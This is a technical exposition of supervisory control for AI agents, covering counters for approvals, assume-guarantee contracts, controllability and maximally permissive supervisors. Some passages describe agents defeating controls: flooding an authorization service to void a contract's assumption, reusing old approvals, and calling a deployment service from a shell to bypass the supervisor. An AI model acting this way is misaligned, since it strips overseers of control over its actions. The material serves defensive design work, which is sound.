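The refund rule above has a gap because a single approval permits any number of refunds. Under a stricter rule, executions may never outnumber approvals. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, show that no finite automaton can express this rule when the number of approvals is unlimited.

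Suppose an automaton could. It has finitely many states, so for some `m < n` it must be in the same state after `m` approvals as after `n`. Let `n` executions follow. All of them are allowed after `n` approvals, but at least one is not allowed after `m`. The automaton starts from the same state in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is a contradiction.

A counter solves the problem:

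`unspent = initial approvals + new approvals − executions`

The supervisor blocks an execution whenever the counter is at zero. Gu and Zhu implement this in a Petri net, a model in which "places" hold marks and actions add or remove them. Each approval adds a mark to one place and each execution removes one. The same construction enforces any upper limit on a weighted sum of action counts, such as a budget, provided that the supervisor can block the actions that use it up. In ConGolog, the specification could be

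`(approve | [(Unspent > 0)?; exec])*`

where `Unspent` is a fluent that `approve` raises by one and `exec` lowers by one.

The counting rule is consistent with Schneider's result, because it is a safety property and Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states. In practice, the counter needs little memory, since 20 bits are enough to count to a million. A finite automaton also works if there is a fixed limit on the number of unspent approvals. ContrAgent keeps its counters outside the automaton and passes the automaton only the truth value of conditions such as "at most two transfers so far".

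Gu and Zhu distinguish between conditions that an action only checks and conditions that it uses up. The LTLf formula only checks whether an approval has occurred, so an attacker can reuse an old one. The counter prevents this by using up one approval per execution. Gu and Zhu also label each mark with a fingerprint of the approved file, so that an approval for one software release cannot be used for another.

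The counter does not guarantee that the agent can finish its task. If a task needs four tool calls and the budget allows three, the agent obeys the limit but cannot finish the task.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Some rules make sense only if the agent's environment cooperates. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption may be that an authorization service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. In the version that Xiao and colleagues use, the contract also includes a set of observable conditions, and the assumption and guarantee are written in LTLf with arithmetic comparisons. A complete run satisfies the contract if it violates the assumption or satisfies the guarantee.

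During a run, ContrAgent assigns each contract one of three values. A contract is "idle" if the assumption is permanently violated, "fail" if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not, and "active" otherwise. An active contract may still contain open obligations. Distinguishing "idle" from "fail" helps an operator find out whether the agent or its environment caused a problem.

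Like other "if-then" specifications, a contract gives the agent an incentive to make the "if" part, the assumption, false. Xiao and colleagues restrict assumptions to conditions that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The agent may still influence these indirectly, for example by flooding the authorization service with requests until it fails. ContrAgent partly prevents this by also blocking events that would permanently violate an assumption.

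### Rules that conflict

Safety rules are easy to combine. Schneider notes that several monitors running side by side, each with its own rule, together enforce all the rules. Blocking additional actions never breaks a safety property, but the combined rules may leave the agent with few or no permitted actions.

ContrAgent checks for conflicts between contracts before the agent starts. It tests whether any trace satisfies the assumptions and guarantees of all contracts at once. If none does, it searches for the smallest sets of contracts that cannot all hold at once. It reports a conflict only if the assumptions in such a set are compatible, since otherwise the contracts never apply at the same time.

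A test of this kind can miss conflicts between conditional rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to write a log entry immediately after a refund, and another requires it to notify the customer immediately after a refund. The agent can do only one thing at a time, so the two rules together unintentionally ban refunds. A trace without refunds satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. The author could discover the conflict by adding "eventually issue a refund" to the rules and testing again.

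Research on norms often settles conflicts between obligations by priority. In an example from *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023), a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. The paper's method ranks the obligations and looks for the solution with the least serious violations, so the parent helps the child and misses dinner.

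The method also filtered the moves of a trained agent in the video game Pac-Man, under the rule that it must not eat ghosts. The agent was sometimes trapped between two ghosts and had to eat one. It ate about 31 ghosts in total over 1,000 games. A supervisor that blocked every forbidden move would have left the trapped agent with no move. To guarantee that the agent follows the rule, a supervisor would have to keep it out of such traps, if that is possible. The method instead ranks violations, which lets a trapped agent choose the least bad move but does not guarantee compliance.

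### Duties that arise from a violation

Some rules apply only after another rule has been broken. In an example that Hatschka and colleagues discuss, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is better than a green one, but it still violates the ban. An exception, in contrast, lifts the ban in certain cases. Cottages by the sea are exempt, so their fences may be any colour.

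In LTLf, the two rules are `G ¬fence` and `G(fence → white)`. If the supervisor can enforce the first, the second never applies. If the two are combined into one formula, a fence of any colour permanently violates it, and the supervisor then has no reason to prefer white. If the rules are kept separate, the supervisor can still enforce the second after the first has been violated. In the same way, an agent that has issued a refund without approval can still be required to report it.

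### From written policy to formal rule

A supervisor enforces the formal rule, which may differ from what the policy's writer meant. Even "no refund before approval" could mean that one approval covers all later refunds, that each refund uses up an approval, or that the approval must concern the same order. Schneider recommends testing a formal rule on concrete scenarios. Two runs are enough to distinguish these readings: one approval followed by two refunds for the same order, and an approval for one order followed by a refund for another.

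Language models now do part of the translation. In ContrAgent, a model turns each sentence into a formula with placeholders, and a conventional program replaces the placeholders with conditions from a fixed list. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language so a person can review it. Xiao and colleagues have left proving that fully automatic translation is correct for future work.

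Li and colleagues describe a typical error. A written policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model omitted the word "bulk" from the rule, so the monitor flagged the agent for rescheduling a single event. A rule that is too weak is harder to notice, because the monitor raises no alert when the agent violates the policy.

A correct formula can also fail if its basic statements don't cover everything they should. Schneider's example rule, that a program must not send messages after reading a file, works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent that ran a script to archive a file. The policy required an integrity check before deletion, but the monitor could not detect that the file had been archived or deleted because both steps happened inside the script.

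Sometimes the written policy is defective, and a faithful translation into constraints would reproduce the defect. Li and colleagues examined skills that companies had published and found that NVIDIA's instructions for submitting computing jobs set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. An example in Cloudflare's documents passed a secret through the command line, contrary to a rule in the same package.

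## Actions that the supervisor cannot prevent

In practice, a supervisor can rarely block every action. De Giacomo and colleagues return to their babysitter example, but now it has rained and the child must not get muddy. The babysitter can keep the child indoors, but can't stop the child from getting muddy once they are in the garden. The babysitter may therefore have to forbid going out, even though going out is harmless in itself.

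Suppose the child's program is

`playIndoors | (goOut; (swing | getMuddy))`

Intersecting the child's program with a specification that forbids `getMuddy` gives `playIndoors | (goOut; swing)`, in which the child can go out and stay clean. The babysitter cannot enforce this program because it requires preventing `getMuddy` in the garden, which is impossible.

### What counts as uncontrollable

An action is uncontrollable if the supervisor cannot prevent it once it is possible. It still has preconditions, so the supervisor can influence it by controlling which situations arise. For example, a child can't get muddy indoors, so a supervisor can prevent this by keeping the child inside.

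De Giacomo and colleagues use a fluent, `Au(a, s)`, which is true if action `a` is uncontrollable in situation `s`. In the theory of Ramadge and Wonham, each event is either controllable or uncontrollable for good. With a fluent, this can change during a run. For example, the babysitter may be able to keep the child clean while holding their hand:

`Au(getMuddy, s) ≡ ¬HandHeld(s)`

If the babysitter can also prevent the child from letting go, the child may go out after all.

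Uncontrollable actions represent several kinds of events:

- **Replies from outside systems.** Banihashemi (2017), in *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, describes a travel planner that asks hotels whether they have a room. A supervisor can block the question but cannot choose the answer.
- **Accidents.** In the delivery example of Banihashemi and colleagues, bad weather or road maintenance may delay a shipment.
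- **Other people's decisions.** The travel planner's client picks a hotel from the proposals.
- **Conduct that should remain the agent's own.** The supervisor has no authority over these actions. Banihashemi also mentions events that designers make uncontrollable by choice because they have high priority. An emergency stop would be an example.

For language-model agents, Gu and Zhu classify tool calls, outgoing messages and writes to memory as controllable, since the software around the model can refuse them. They classify tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. The supervisor can therefore refuse a tool call, but it has to accept any result once the call has started.

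### The controllability condition

A specification is controllable if no uncontrollable action of the agent can break it. Let `δB` be the agent's program, `δS` the specification, `w` a sequence of actions and `u` a single action. The condition of De Giacomo and colleagues is that, for all `w` and `u`:

if `w ∈ GR(δS, s)`, `Au(u, do(w, s))` and `wu ∈ GR(δB, s)`, then `wu ∈ GR(δS, s)`

If the actions so far, `w`, are a good run of the specification, and an uncontrollable action `u` can come next on a good run of the agent, then the specification must also be able to continue after `u`. Banihashemi summarizes this as "if something cannot be prevented, it must be legal". The ban on mud fails this condition when `w` is `goOut` and `u` is `getMuddy`.

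Control theorists usually write the condition as `K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄`. Here `K` is the set of complete runs that the specification allows, `K̄` contains these runs and all their beginnings, `Σu` is the set of uncontrollable events, and `L(G)` contains every run the plant can produce, complete or not.

*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) tests the condition on a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The robot can reach the goal safely by `acb`, `adf` or `bcf`, where each letter stands for a move. Only `d` is uncontrollable, because a disturbance may cause it.

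| Moves so far | Can `d` come next? | Specification {acb, adf, bcf} | Specification {adf, bcf} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | allows `d` | allows `d` |
| a, c | yes, into the danger zone | does not allow `d`, so it fails | never allows `c` after `a` |

The specification with three routes fails because `d` may follow `ac`. The specification passes without the route `acb`, and the supervisor can then enforce it by blocking `c` and another move, `e`, after `a`.

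However, this supervisor leaves only the disturbance `d` possible after `a`, so the robot cannot reach the goal unless `d` occurs. The supervised robot still counts as nonblocking because `d` could occur, even if nobody can cause it.

A specification that allows everything the agent can do always passes, and so does one that allows no runs at all. The second passes only because it contains no runs to check. No supervisor can enforce it, since even an agent that does nothing produces the empty run.

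### Two gaps in the condition for agent programs

De Giacomo and colleagues check an uncontrollable action only if it lies on a good run of the agent, whereas `L(G)` also includes runs that cannot be completed. They assume that the agent looks ahead and avoids its own dead ends, which is plausible for the agent's choices but not for accidents. Suppose the child's program requires a bath after `getMuddy`, and there is no hot water. Then `goOut, getMuddy` is not a good run, so the ban on getting muddy satisfies their condition even though the child can still get muddy.

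Banihashemi and colleagues acknowledge that outside events could take the agent outside its good runs. They assume this does not happen, because they are mainly interested in sensor reports and requests, and they leave adversarial events to future work. De Giacomo and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to let the agent's program stop at any point. All its partial runs are then good, and the condition covers every uncontrollable action the agent can perform.

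The other gap appears in Banihashemi's travel planner. A client rules out hotel X but might still choose it if it appears among the proposals. The choice breaks no rule, and the specification can continue without a booking, so the choice passes the condition at this point. But the planner's program must then book the chosen hotel, and it gets stuck if the supervisor blocks the booking.

A run that is good for both the agent and the specification is not always good for their intersection, although De Giacomo and colleagues remark that it is. The dead end in the intersection of `a; b` and `a; c` is a counterexample. It is safer to apply the condition only to runs that both programs can complete. Liu and colleagues do the equivalent for automata by first intersecting the specification with the plant's completed runs. Under this stricter test, hotel X must not appear among the proposals, although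 the planner may still ask whether it has rooms.

### When a specification fails

One response to a specification that fails is to drop its constraints on uncontrollable actions. De Giacomo and colleagues call this relaxed supervision. They first remove every uncontrollable action from the specification, replacing it with a test that is always true. The resulting program, written `pj(δS, Au)`, then runs concurrently with one that allows any uncontrollable action at any time:

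`rl(δS, Au) = pj(δS, Au) ‖ (πa.Au(a)?; a)*`

The relaxed specification always satisfies the controllability condition. Relaxing works well if the original failed only because its author forgot something. For example, `pickUp(P); deliver(P)` fails if a phone may ring on the way, because it doesn't include ringing. The relaxed version allows the phone to ring at any time but still requires the robot to pick up the parcel before delivering it.

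But relaxation can also bring back runs that the specification was meant to exclude. Take the agent that uses, repairs and discards objects, under the rule that each object may break at most once, and suppose that nobody can prevent a break. Removing `break(x)` from the specification leaves two adjacent loops of uses and repairs, which have to be merged to keep the program situation-determined. The relaxed specification is then

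`[πx.Available(x)?; (use(x) | repair(x))*; discard(x)]* ‖ (πx.break(x))*`

It allows everything the agent could do anyway, including breaking the same object ten times.

Relaxation can even weaken a specification that passes. Suppose an alarm is uncontrollable and a robot has the program

`move*; (nil | (alarm; (move | stop)))`

The specification `move*; (nil | (alarm; stop))` requires the robot to stop after an alarm, which a supervisor can enforce by blocking `move`. The relaxed specification, `(move*; (nil | stop)) ‖ alarm*`, no longer requires the robot to stop after an alarm, so it may keep moving. De Giacomo and colleagues note that relaxation can change the result even for a controllable specification, although the inclusion in their printed formula is reversed.

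The other response is to keep the specification and forbid more controllable actions. The babysitter keeps the child indoors, and in Liu and colleagues' example the robot gives up the route `acb`. De Giacomo and colleagues prefer this approach, which leads to the maximally permissive supervisor. It is appropriate when the specification must hold, but it can rule out many harmless runs.

### Definitions for nondeterministic systems

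Keiren and Reniers (2025) compare ten definitions of controllability, including their own reformulation of the standard condition, in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*. If the plant and the supervisor are both deterministic, most of the definitions that apply are equivalent, though a few are stricter. If either is nondeterministic, the same history can lead to different states, and the definitions diverge.

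Suppose the plant is `a; (u | c)`, where `u` is uncontrollable, and the supervisor is the nondeterministic program

`(a; (u | c)) | (a; c)`

The supervisor can produce the sequence `au`, so it meets the standard condition, which compares only sequences. But if it takes its second branch, it would have to block `u`, which it cannot do. Two equivalent definitions, one by Flordal and Malik and one by Kushi and Takai, exclude this supervisor by requiring it to allow `u` in every state it may be in after `a`.

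These stricter definitions also have a problem when the plant is nondeterministic. Suppose the plant is `(a; u) | (a; c)` and the supervisor is `a; (u | c)`, which blocks nothing. This supervisor satisfies the definitions. However, Keiren and Reniers argue that in practice one should compare the supervised plant with the original plant, and one of their examples, which has this structure, fails that comparison. After `a`, the supervised plant may be in the branch where `u` is impossible, while the original plant can produce `au`. Under the definitions, this counts as disabling `u`, although the supervised plant behaves exactly like the original.

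Keiren and Reniers still consider both definitions adequate for supervised plants, and also a third that is equivalent to them in this setting. Situation-determined programs avoid the problem, but the real system may still have it if the modeller has hidden some of the agent's choices.

### Who decides what is preventable

The line between preventable and unpreventable actions is a modelling choice, so any guarantee depends on where the modeller draws it. Classifying a preventable action as unpreventable has different consequences from the opposite error, as the table shows for the agent that may break each object at most once.

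| | Model treats breaks as preventable | Model treats breaks as unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks are preventable | The agent can keep using a repaired object, and the supervisor blocks a second break | The agent must discard an object after its first repair, although further use would be safe |
| Breaks are unpreventable | The agent can keep using a repaired object, which may break again and violate the specification | The agent must discard an object after its first repair, and the specification holds |

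Treating a controllable action as uncontrollable reduces the agent's options but does not endanger the specification, because a specification that passes with an action listed as uncontrollable also passes with it listed as controllable. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore treat actions not known to be controllable as uncontrollable. However, treating too many actions this way may leave the agent with no way to complete its task.

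The opposite error, modelling an action as controllable when the supervisor cannot prevent it, can invalidate the guarantee. It can result from how the supervisor is installed, even if the model looks reasonable. In an example from Gu and Zhu, a supervisor checks every software release that an agent proposes, but the agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell. Sandboxing can prevent this, as can a trusted broker that holds the service's credentials, so that the agent cannot use the service without the supervisor's approval.

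A correct classification is not enough if the supervisor is not informed when an uncontrollable event occurs. Gu and Zhu describe an incident that should freeze all releases. Nobody reports it to the supervisor, so the supervisor still allows a release. Sandboxing the agent does not help, because the missing information comes from elsewhere. Gu and Zhu suggest that, before allowing each release, the supervisor could check for a freeze with the system that declares it.

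## The least restrictive supervisor

If an uncontrollable action can break a specification, a supervisor may still be able to enforce the specification by blocking actions that are harmless in themselves. Usually several supervisors can do this, and some block more than others. The maximally permissive supervisor enforces the specification and allows every run that any other enforcing supervisor allows.

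*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour in any order after someone presses its button. The specification allows two recipes: one round of grinding and two of brewing, or two rounds of grinding and three of brewing. After the first round of grinding, the maximally permissive supervisor allows both grinding and brewing, so the machine can still follow either recipe. A supervisor that allowed only the first recipe would also meet the specification, but it would needlessly rule out the second.

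At the other extreme, a supervisor can block everything it is able to block. The coffee machine would then take an order but never pour the coffee. If the agent can violate a prohibition even under this supervisor, no supervisor can enforce that prohibition, because every other supervisor allows at least as much. Ehlers and colleagues point out that this makes blocking everything a quick test of whether a prohibition can be enforced, but rarely a useful way to supervise an agent.

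### Definition

De Giacomo and colleagues define the maximally permissive supervisor through sets of complete runs. Let `C` be `CR(δB & δS, s)`, the set of complete runs that both the agent's program and the specification allow. For any set `E` of runs from `C`, let `Ē` contain these runs and all their beginnings. The set `E` is controllable if the following holds for all `w` and `u`:

if `w ∈ Ē`, `Au(u, do(w, s))` and `wu ∈ GR(δB, s)`, then `wu ∈ Ē`

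This is the controllability condition from the previous section, applied to a set of runs instead of a program. To enforce a nonempty controllable set, the supervisor blocks every controllable action that would take the agent out of `Ē`. It does not need to block uncontrollable actions, because the condition ensures that they keep the agent inside `Ē`.

The maximally permissive supervisor allows the union of all these sets:

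`mps(δB, δS, s) = ⋃ {E | E ⊆ C and E is controllable}`

### Existence and uniqueness

The proof that this union is the largest controllable set has three steps.

1. **At least one set qualifies.** The empty set has no runs and no beginnings, so no uncontrollable action can lead out of it.
2. **The union qualifies.** Call the union `M`. Each of its runs comes from some `E ⊆ C`, so `M ⊆ C`. Now let `w` be the beginning of a run in `M`, and let `u` be an uncontrollable action that can come next on a good run of the agent. The run that starts with `w` belongs to one of the controllable sets, say `E`. Because `E` is controllable, `wu` is also the beginning of a run in `E`. This run is in `M` too, so `u` does not lead out of `M̄`.
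3. **No other set is as large.** `M` contains every controllable subset of `C` by construction. If another controllable subset also contained all of them, it would contain `M`, and `M` would contain it, so the two would be equal.

The proof holds even if the sets, runs or actions are infinite in number. It shows only that the set of runs is unique. Two supervisors can differ as functions but allow the same runs, so the agent behaves the same under both. For example, only one of them might allow `deliver(P)` when the robot has no parcel.

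De Giacomo and colleagues also state that `mps` allows every complete run that any controllable specification within `δS` allows. This is true only under the stricter test from the previous section, which considers only runs that both programs can complete. The travel planner is a counterexample under the original condition. Its specification meets that condition and allows runs in which the planner proposes hotel X and the client picks another hotel. But the client could also pick X and leave the planner stuck, so no controllable set contains these runs.

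### When there is no single best supervisor

The second step of the proof relies on the union of controllable sets being controllable. This premise would fail if supervisors had to come from a family that is not closed under union. There could then be several supervisors that cannot be relaxed further, none of which allows everything the others allow.

Suppose a supervisor may only use a fixed list of banned actions. A kitchen robot can open the gas and light a match, and the specification forbids doing both. One list bans opening the gas, and another bans lighting a match. Neither list is less restrictive than the other, and an empty list would allow an explosion. A supervisor that remembers past actions can be less restrictive than both lists, because it can allow either action first and then block the other.

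Limited observation causes the same problem. In the earlier example, a robot enters corridor A or B unseen and may drive on only in A. Suppose the supervisor can disable actions but not force them. It can either close corridor B and let the robot drive on, or leave both corridors open and block driving on. To allow exactly the union of these two sets of runs, it would have to block `drive` in B but allow it in A, which it cannot do because it cannot tell the corridors apart. The proof fails because the supervisor must treat histories it cannot distinguish alike, even when they come from different sets in the union.

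Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restored closure under union with a stricter requirement. They fix a larger set of runs in advance and require the supervisor to treat histories that look alike in the same way throughout this set, even histories the supervisor itself prevents. If the fixed set contains every run that the corridor specification allows, the supervisor that closes B no longer qualifies, because it would also have to allow driving on in B. In the largest set of runs that still qualifies, the robot can enter either corridor and stop. The stricter requirement therefore gives a single best solution only by excluding a supervisor that would have worked.

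An older requirement, normality, is also closed under union but prevents the supervisor from blocking any action it cannot observe. Cai and colleagues obtained larger sets of allowed runs with their own requirement than with normality in two examples, a guideway and a system of automated guided vehicles.

Requiring that the agent finishes can also mean that there is no least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a robot that holds a parcel has the program `ringBell*; deliver(P)`, never stands still, and must eventually deliver the parcel whatever it chooses. A supervisor that allows at most ten rings guarantees delivery, but so does one that allows eleven, which is less restrictive. Any limit can be raised in this way, but with no limit the robot could ring for ever. Supervisory control avoids the problem because it requires only that delivery always remains possible, which is true even without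 a limit.

*A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) describes this difference using games between a supervisor and a plant. In a standard Büchi game, one player must ensure that the play reaches certain states again and again, and there may be no most permissive strategy. The game that corresponds to supervisory control has one because of the assumption that the plant will eventually finish if the supervisor leaves it a way to do so.

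### Three worked cases

**One run survives.** The program `a | (b; (c | u))` has the complete runs `a`, `bc` and `bu`. The specification forbids `u`, which is uncontrollable, so `C` is `{a, bc}`. This set has four subsets:

| Set of runs | Controllable? |
|---|---|
| ∅ | yes |
| {a} | yes |
| {bc} | no, because `u` may follow `b` |
| {a, bc} | no, because `u` may follow `b` |

The union of the controllable sets is `{a}`, so the supervisor blocks `b` at the start.

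If the program is only `b; (c | u)`, then `C` is `{bc}`, which is not controllable, so only the empty set remains.

**Infinitely many runs remain.** In the third case, the agent uses, repairs and discards objects. The specification allows each object to break at most once, and nobody can prevent a break. If the agent uses an object again after repairing it, the object could break a second time. No run in `C` continues after a second break, so no controllable set contains a run in which the agent uses a repaired object.

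After a repair, the agent's program allows only another use or a discard. The remaining runs in `C` are therefore those in which the agent discards every repaired object at once. They form a controllable set, because an object can break only after a use, and any object that the agent uses in these runs has never broken before. The runs of the maximally permissive supervisor are those of the program

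`[πx.Available(x)?; (nil | [use(x); use(x)*; (nil | [break(x); repair(x)])]); discard(x)]*`

The agent may use an unbroken object any number of times. However, the supervisor rules out the runs in which a repaired object would have lasted, because it cannot predict which objects will break again.

### Computing the supervisor for finitely many states

Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute the largest controllable set. They defined an operator `Ω` on sets of runs and applied it repeatedly, starting with the given set `L`:

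`K0 = L`, `Kj+1 = Ω(Kj)`

The largest controllable set is the largest one that `Ω` leaves unchanged. If finite automata can describe the sets involved, the sequence reaches it after finitely many steps.

It is easier to follow the computation on states. Each state has to record the progress of both the agent and the specification. Schmuck and colleagues achieve this by adding one state to the specification's automaton for everything it does not allow, and then running this automaton in step with the agent's. The supervisor must keep the agent out of the combined states that violate the specification. The computation then goes as follows:

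1. Remove all forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable step leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no such states left.
3. Remove every state from which the agent can no longer reach an end state through the remaining states.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step 2 nor step 3 removes anything.

The supervisor then allows a controllable step exactly when the step leads to a remaining state. If the computation has removed the start state, no supervisor can enforce the specification and still leave the agent a way to finish.

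This example simplifies one by Gu and Zhu. An agent releases software after a human review. An incident can trigger a freeze, during which no release may go live. Once a rollout has started, nobody can stop it.

| State | Controllable steps | Uncontrollable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ready (start) | request review → Review; cancel → Closed | none |
| Review | none | approve → Approved; reject → Closed |
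| Approved | start → Rollout | none |
| Rollout | none | finish → Live; incident → Frozen |
| Frozen | none | finish → Breach |
| Breach (forbidden) | none | none |
| Live (end) | none | none |
| Closed (end) | none | none |

The first round removes Breach because it is forbidden, then Frozen because the rollout may finish during the freeze, and then Rollout because an incident may occur. Approved then has no next state left, so step 3 removes it. Review stays for now because a rejection would still lead to an end.

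In the second round, Review goes as well, because the reviewer may approve the release and nobody can prevent this.

| Round | Removed in steps 1 and 2 | Removed in step 3 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach, Frozen, Rollout | Approved | Ready, Review, Live, Closed |
| 2 | Review | none | Ready, Live, Closed |
| 3 | none | none | Ready, Live, Closed |

The supervisor therefore blocks `request review` and allows only `cancel`. Stopping after the first round would have let the agent request a review and receive an approval that it could never use.

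The computation never removes more states than necessary. If no uncontrollable step can leave a set of permitted states, and the agent can reach an end from each of them without leaving the set, then the computation keeps the whole set. While all of the set's states are still present, none of them meets a condition for removal, so the computation cannot remove a first one.

The state Live remains in the final set, although the supervised agent can't reach it. Standard methods delete such unreachable states, but Schmuck and colleagues keep them so that their supervisor can resume control if the real system departs from the model and enters one.

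### How the cost grows

Gu and Zhu show that the amount of computation grows at most in proportion to `|Q|²|T|`, where `|Q|` is the number of states and `|T|` the number of different actions. Each removal pass examines at most `|Q||T|` steps. Until the computation ends, at least one of any two consecutive passes removes a state, so the number of passes grows at most in proportion to `|Q|`. For the eight states and seven actions above, the formula gives 448, up to a constant factor.

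The number of states is the larger problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent release agents with eight states each have 8¹⁰ combined states, more than a billion. Nazeem and Reveliotis studied systems in which processes share limited resources and can block one another. For most of the classes of system they considered, computing the maximally permissive supervisor that keeps the processes from getting stuck is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description.

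### Unlimited objects

Finite automata cannot describe the object example when the supply of objects is unlimited. Each object has its own `use`, `break`, `repair` and `discard` actions, so the set of actions is infinite. The states must also record which objects the agent has discarded. The extension to ConGolog by De Giacomo and colleagues covers such programs, and the existence proof still holds because it does not depend on finiteness.

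To turn the result into a program, they added a construct `set(E)`, which can produce exactly the runs in `E`. It can perform an action `a` if some run in `E` starts with `a`, and then continues with what is left of those runs. It may stop if `E` contains the empty run. Their full definition is therefore `mps(δB, δS, s) = set(⋃E)`, where the union is over the same sets as before.

This definition describes the right behaviour but does not provide a way to execute it. `E` may contain infinitely many runs, and `set(E)` would need all of them as input. The object example has a short equivalent program, but some sets of runs have no equivalent finite program. Even with `ringBell` as the only action, any set of whole numbers could be the permitted numbers of rings, and there are more such sets than finite programs.

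No general algorithm can compute the supervisor's decisions either. Suppose an agent may do nothing or perform `start`. After `start`, uncontrollable actions carry out a computation with unlimited memory, one step at a time. The agent may stop at any point, and the specification forbids the action that would end the computation. The maximally permissive supervisor allows `start` if and only if the computation never ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every computation.

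De Giacomo and colleagues describe `set(E)` as "mostly of theoretical interest" and add an operator that chooses the allowed actions while the agent runs. They note that a program has only finitely many configurations if there are finitely many objects. In that case, finite-state methods could produce an executable supervisor in advance. These methods would have to handle actions that are controllable only in some situations, which the computation above can do if each state determines which of its steps the supervisor can block.

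The two approaches can give different results even for a finite system. In the earlier example of the muddy child and the missing hot water, the child may go out under the 2012 definition. The finite-state computation keeps the child indoors because it counts every uncontrollable step, even one after which the agent cannot finish.

### Learning from an empty result

If the computation removes the start state, then no supervisor can enforce the specification on the modelled agent and still leave the agent able to finish, because the computation finds the largest solution. The designer then has to change the system, the specification or the model.

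The order of the removals can show what to change. Gu and Zhu tested five versions of their release agent:

| Version | States in the model | States kept | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can block completion; a freeze never ends | 27 | 22 | no |
| Same, but the agent can abort a rollout | 28 | 25 | no |
| Same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | yes |
| Same, but supervisor cannot block completion | 30 | 24 | no |
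| Same, but publishing is a separate step that the supervisor can block | 32 | 30 | yes |

In the first version, a freeze can leave the agent with an approval it can never use, so the supervisor blocks approvals. A way to abort helps with a rollout that has started, but not with an unused approval. If freezes can end, the agent can wait and deploy later.

The third version works only because the model lets the supervisor stop a running rollout. Gu and Zhu consider this unrealistic, because the deployment infrastructure finishes a rollout without any action by the agent. When they made completion uncontrollable, the computation first removed the states with a running rollout, as in the worked example, which pointed to the deployment mechanism as the cause. In their repaired design, a rollout only prepares the release, and a separate `publish` step makes it live. The supervisor can block this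 step during a freeze and allow it afterwards.

In the fourth version, the computation keeps the start state even though the agent can never deploy anything, so a designer should also check whether the supervised agent can still do its job. This version still treats the human review as controllable. When Gu and Zhu also made the review and the preceding judgement of the test results uncontrollable, only the six end states remained, and no supervisor existed. The worked example would also have an empty result without the `cancel` action.

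Suppose a robot may stop after one delivery, but the specification requires two. Ehlers and colleagues show that, under their definitions, no supervisor can enforce this specification, because a supervisor can't keep the robot from stopping early. De Giacomo and colleagues would count a run that stops early as incomplete, so their version still allows the run with two deliveries.

An empty result may also depend on where the system starts. In an example by Schmuck and colleagues, a machine passes through a state from which an uncontrollable event may take it somewhere it can never finish properly. No solution exists from the machine's starting point, but the supervisor could control it from several later states. If the event is rare, such as one that occurs only when the machine needs maintenance, knowing these states still allows control of normal operation. The guarantee then depends on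 the event not occurring.

If the system cannot be changed, the designer may have to give up part of the specification. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) developed methods for specifications with several objectives that no strategy can guarantee together. One method commits in advance to a maximal set of objectives that it can guarantee. Another maximises the objectives achieved by the end of a run, which may differ between runs. A third also adopts stronger guarantees when an opportunity arises during the run. All three solved a large share of the test problems within the time limit. These methods construct strategies instead of restricting an existing agent, but a designer could use the same idea to decide which objectives to drop before computing a supervisor. Rules that must hold in every run, such as the ban on releases during a freeze, should not be droppable.

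## Choosing the allowed actions while the agent runs

The maximally permissive supervisor may have no finite description, so it cannot always be constructed before the agent starts. De Giacomo and colleagues defined an operator, `δB &Au δS`, that runs the agent's program and the specification side by side and decides on one action at a time. Each decision depends only on the current situation and what remains of the two programs.

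### The test for a single action

Suppose the agent could perform action `a` next in situation `s`. The operator allows `a` under two conditions:

- Both programs can perform `a` in `s`.
- If `a` is controllable, every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow it stays within the specification. Formally, for every such sequence `w`, including the empty one, if `aw ∈ GR(δB, s)`, then `aw ∈ GR(δS, s)`.

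After the action, both programs advance one step, and the operator tests the next action the same way. The supervised agent may stop when both programs may stop.

Uncontrollable actions don't have to meet the second condition, because the supervisor can't block them. The test of the last controllable action before them already covers them. But an uncontrollable action at the very start has no controllable action before it, so no test covers it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that both programs begin with the same controllable action. If they don't, one can add a dummy action such as `begin` to the front of both. If the operator blocks `begin`, the agent should not start at all, because an uncontrollable action could break the specification before the supervisor could block anything.

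The agent that uses, repairs and discards objects shows how the test works. Each object may break at most once, and nobody can prevent a break.

| Actions on the object so far | Next action | What could follow without the supervisor's consent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | use | a first break | allowed |
| use, break | repair | nothing | allowed |
| use, break, repair | use | a second break | blocked |
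| use, break, repair | discard | nothing | allowed |

These are the decisions of the maximally permissive supervisor, which makes the agent discard every repaired object. The supply of objects may be unlimited, but here the operator only has to consider the object the agent is handling.

### Dead ends that the test does not see

De Giacomo and colleagues state as a theorem that the operator has the same complete runs as the agent under the maximally permissive supervisor:

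`CR(δB &Au δS, s) = CR(δB & mps(δB, δS, s), s)`

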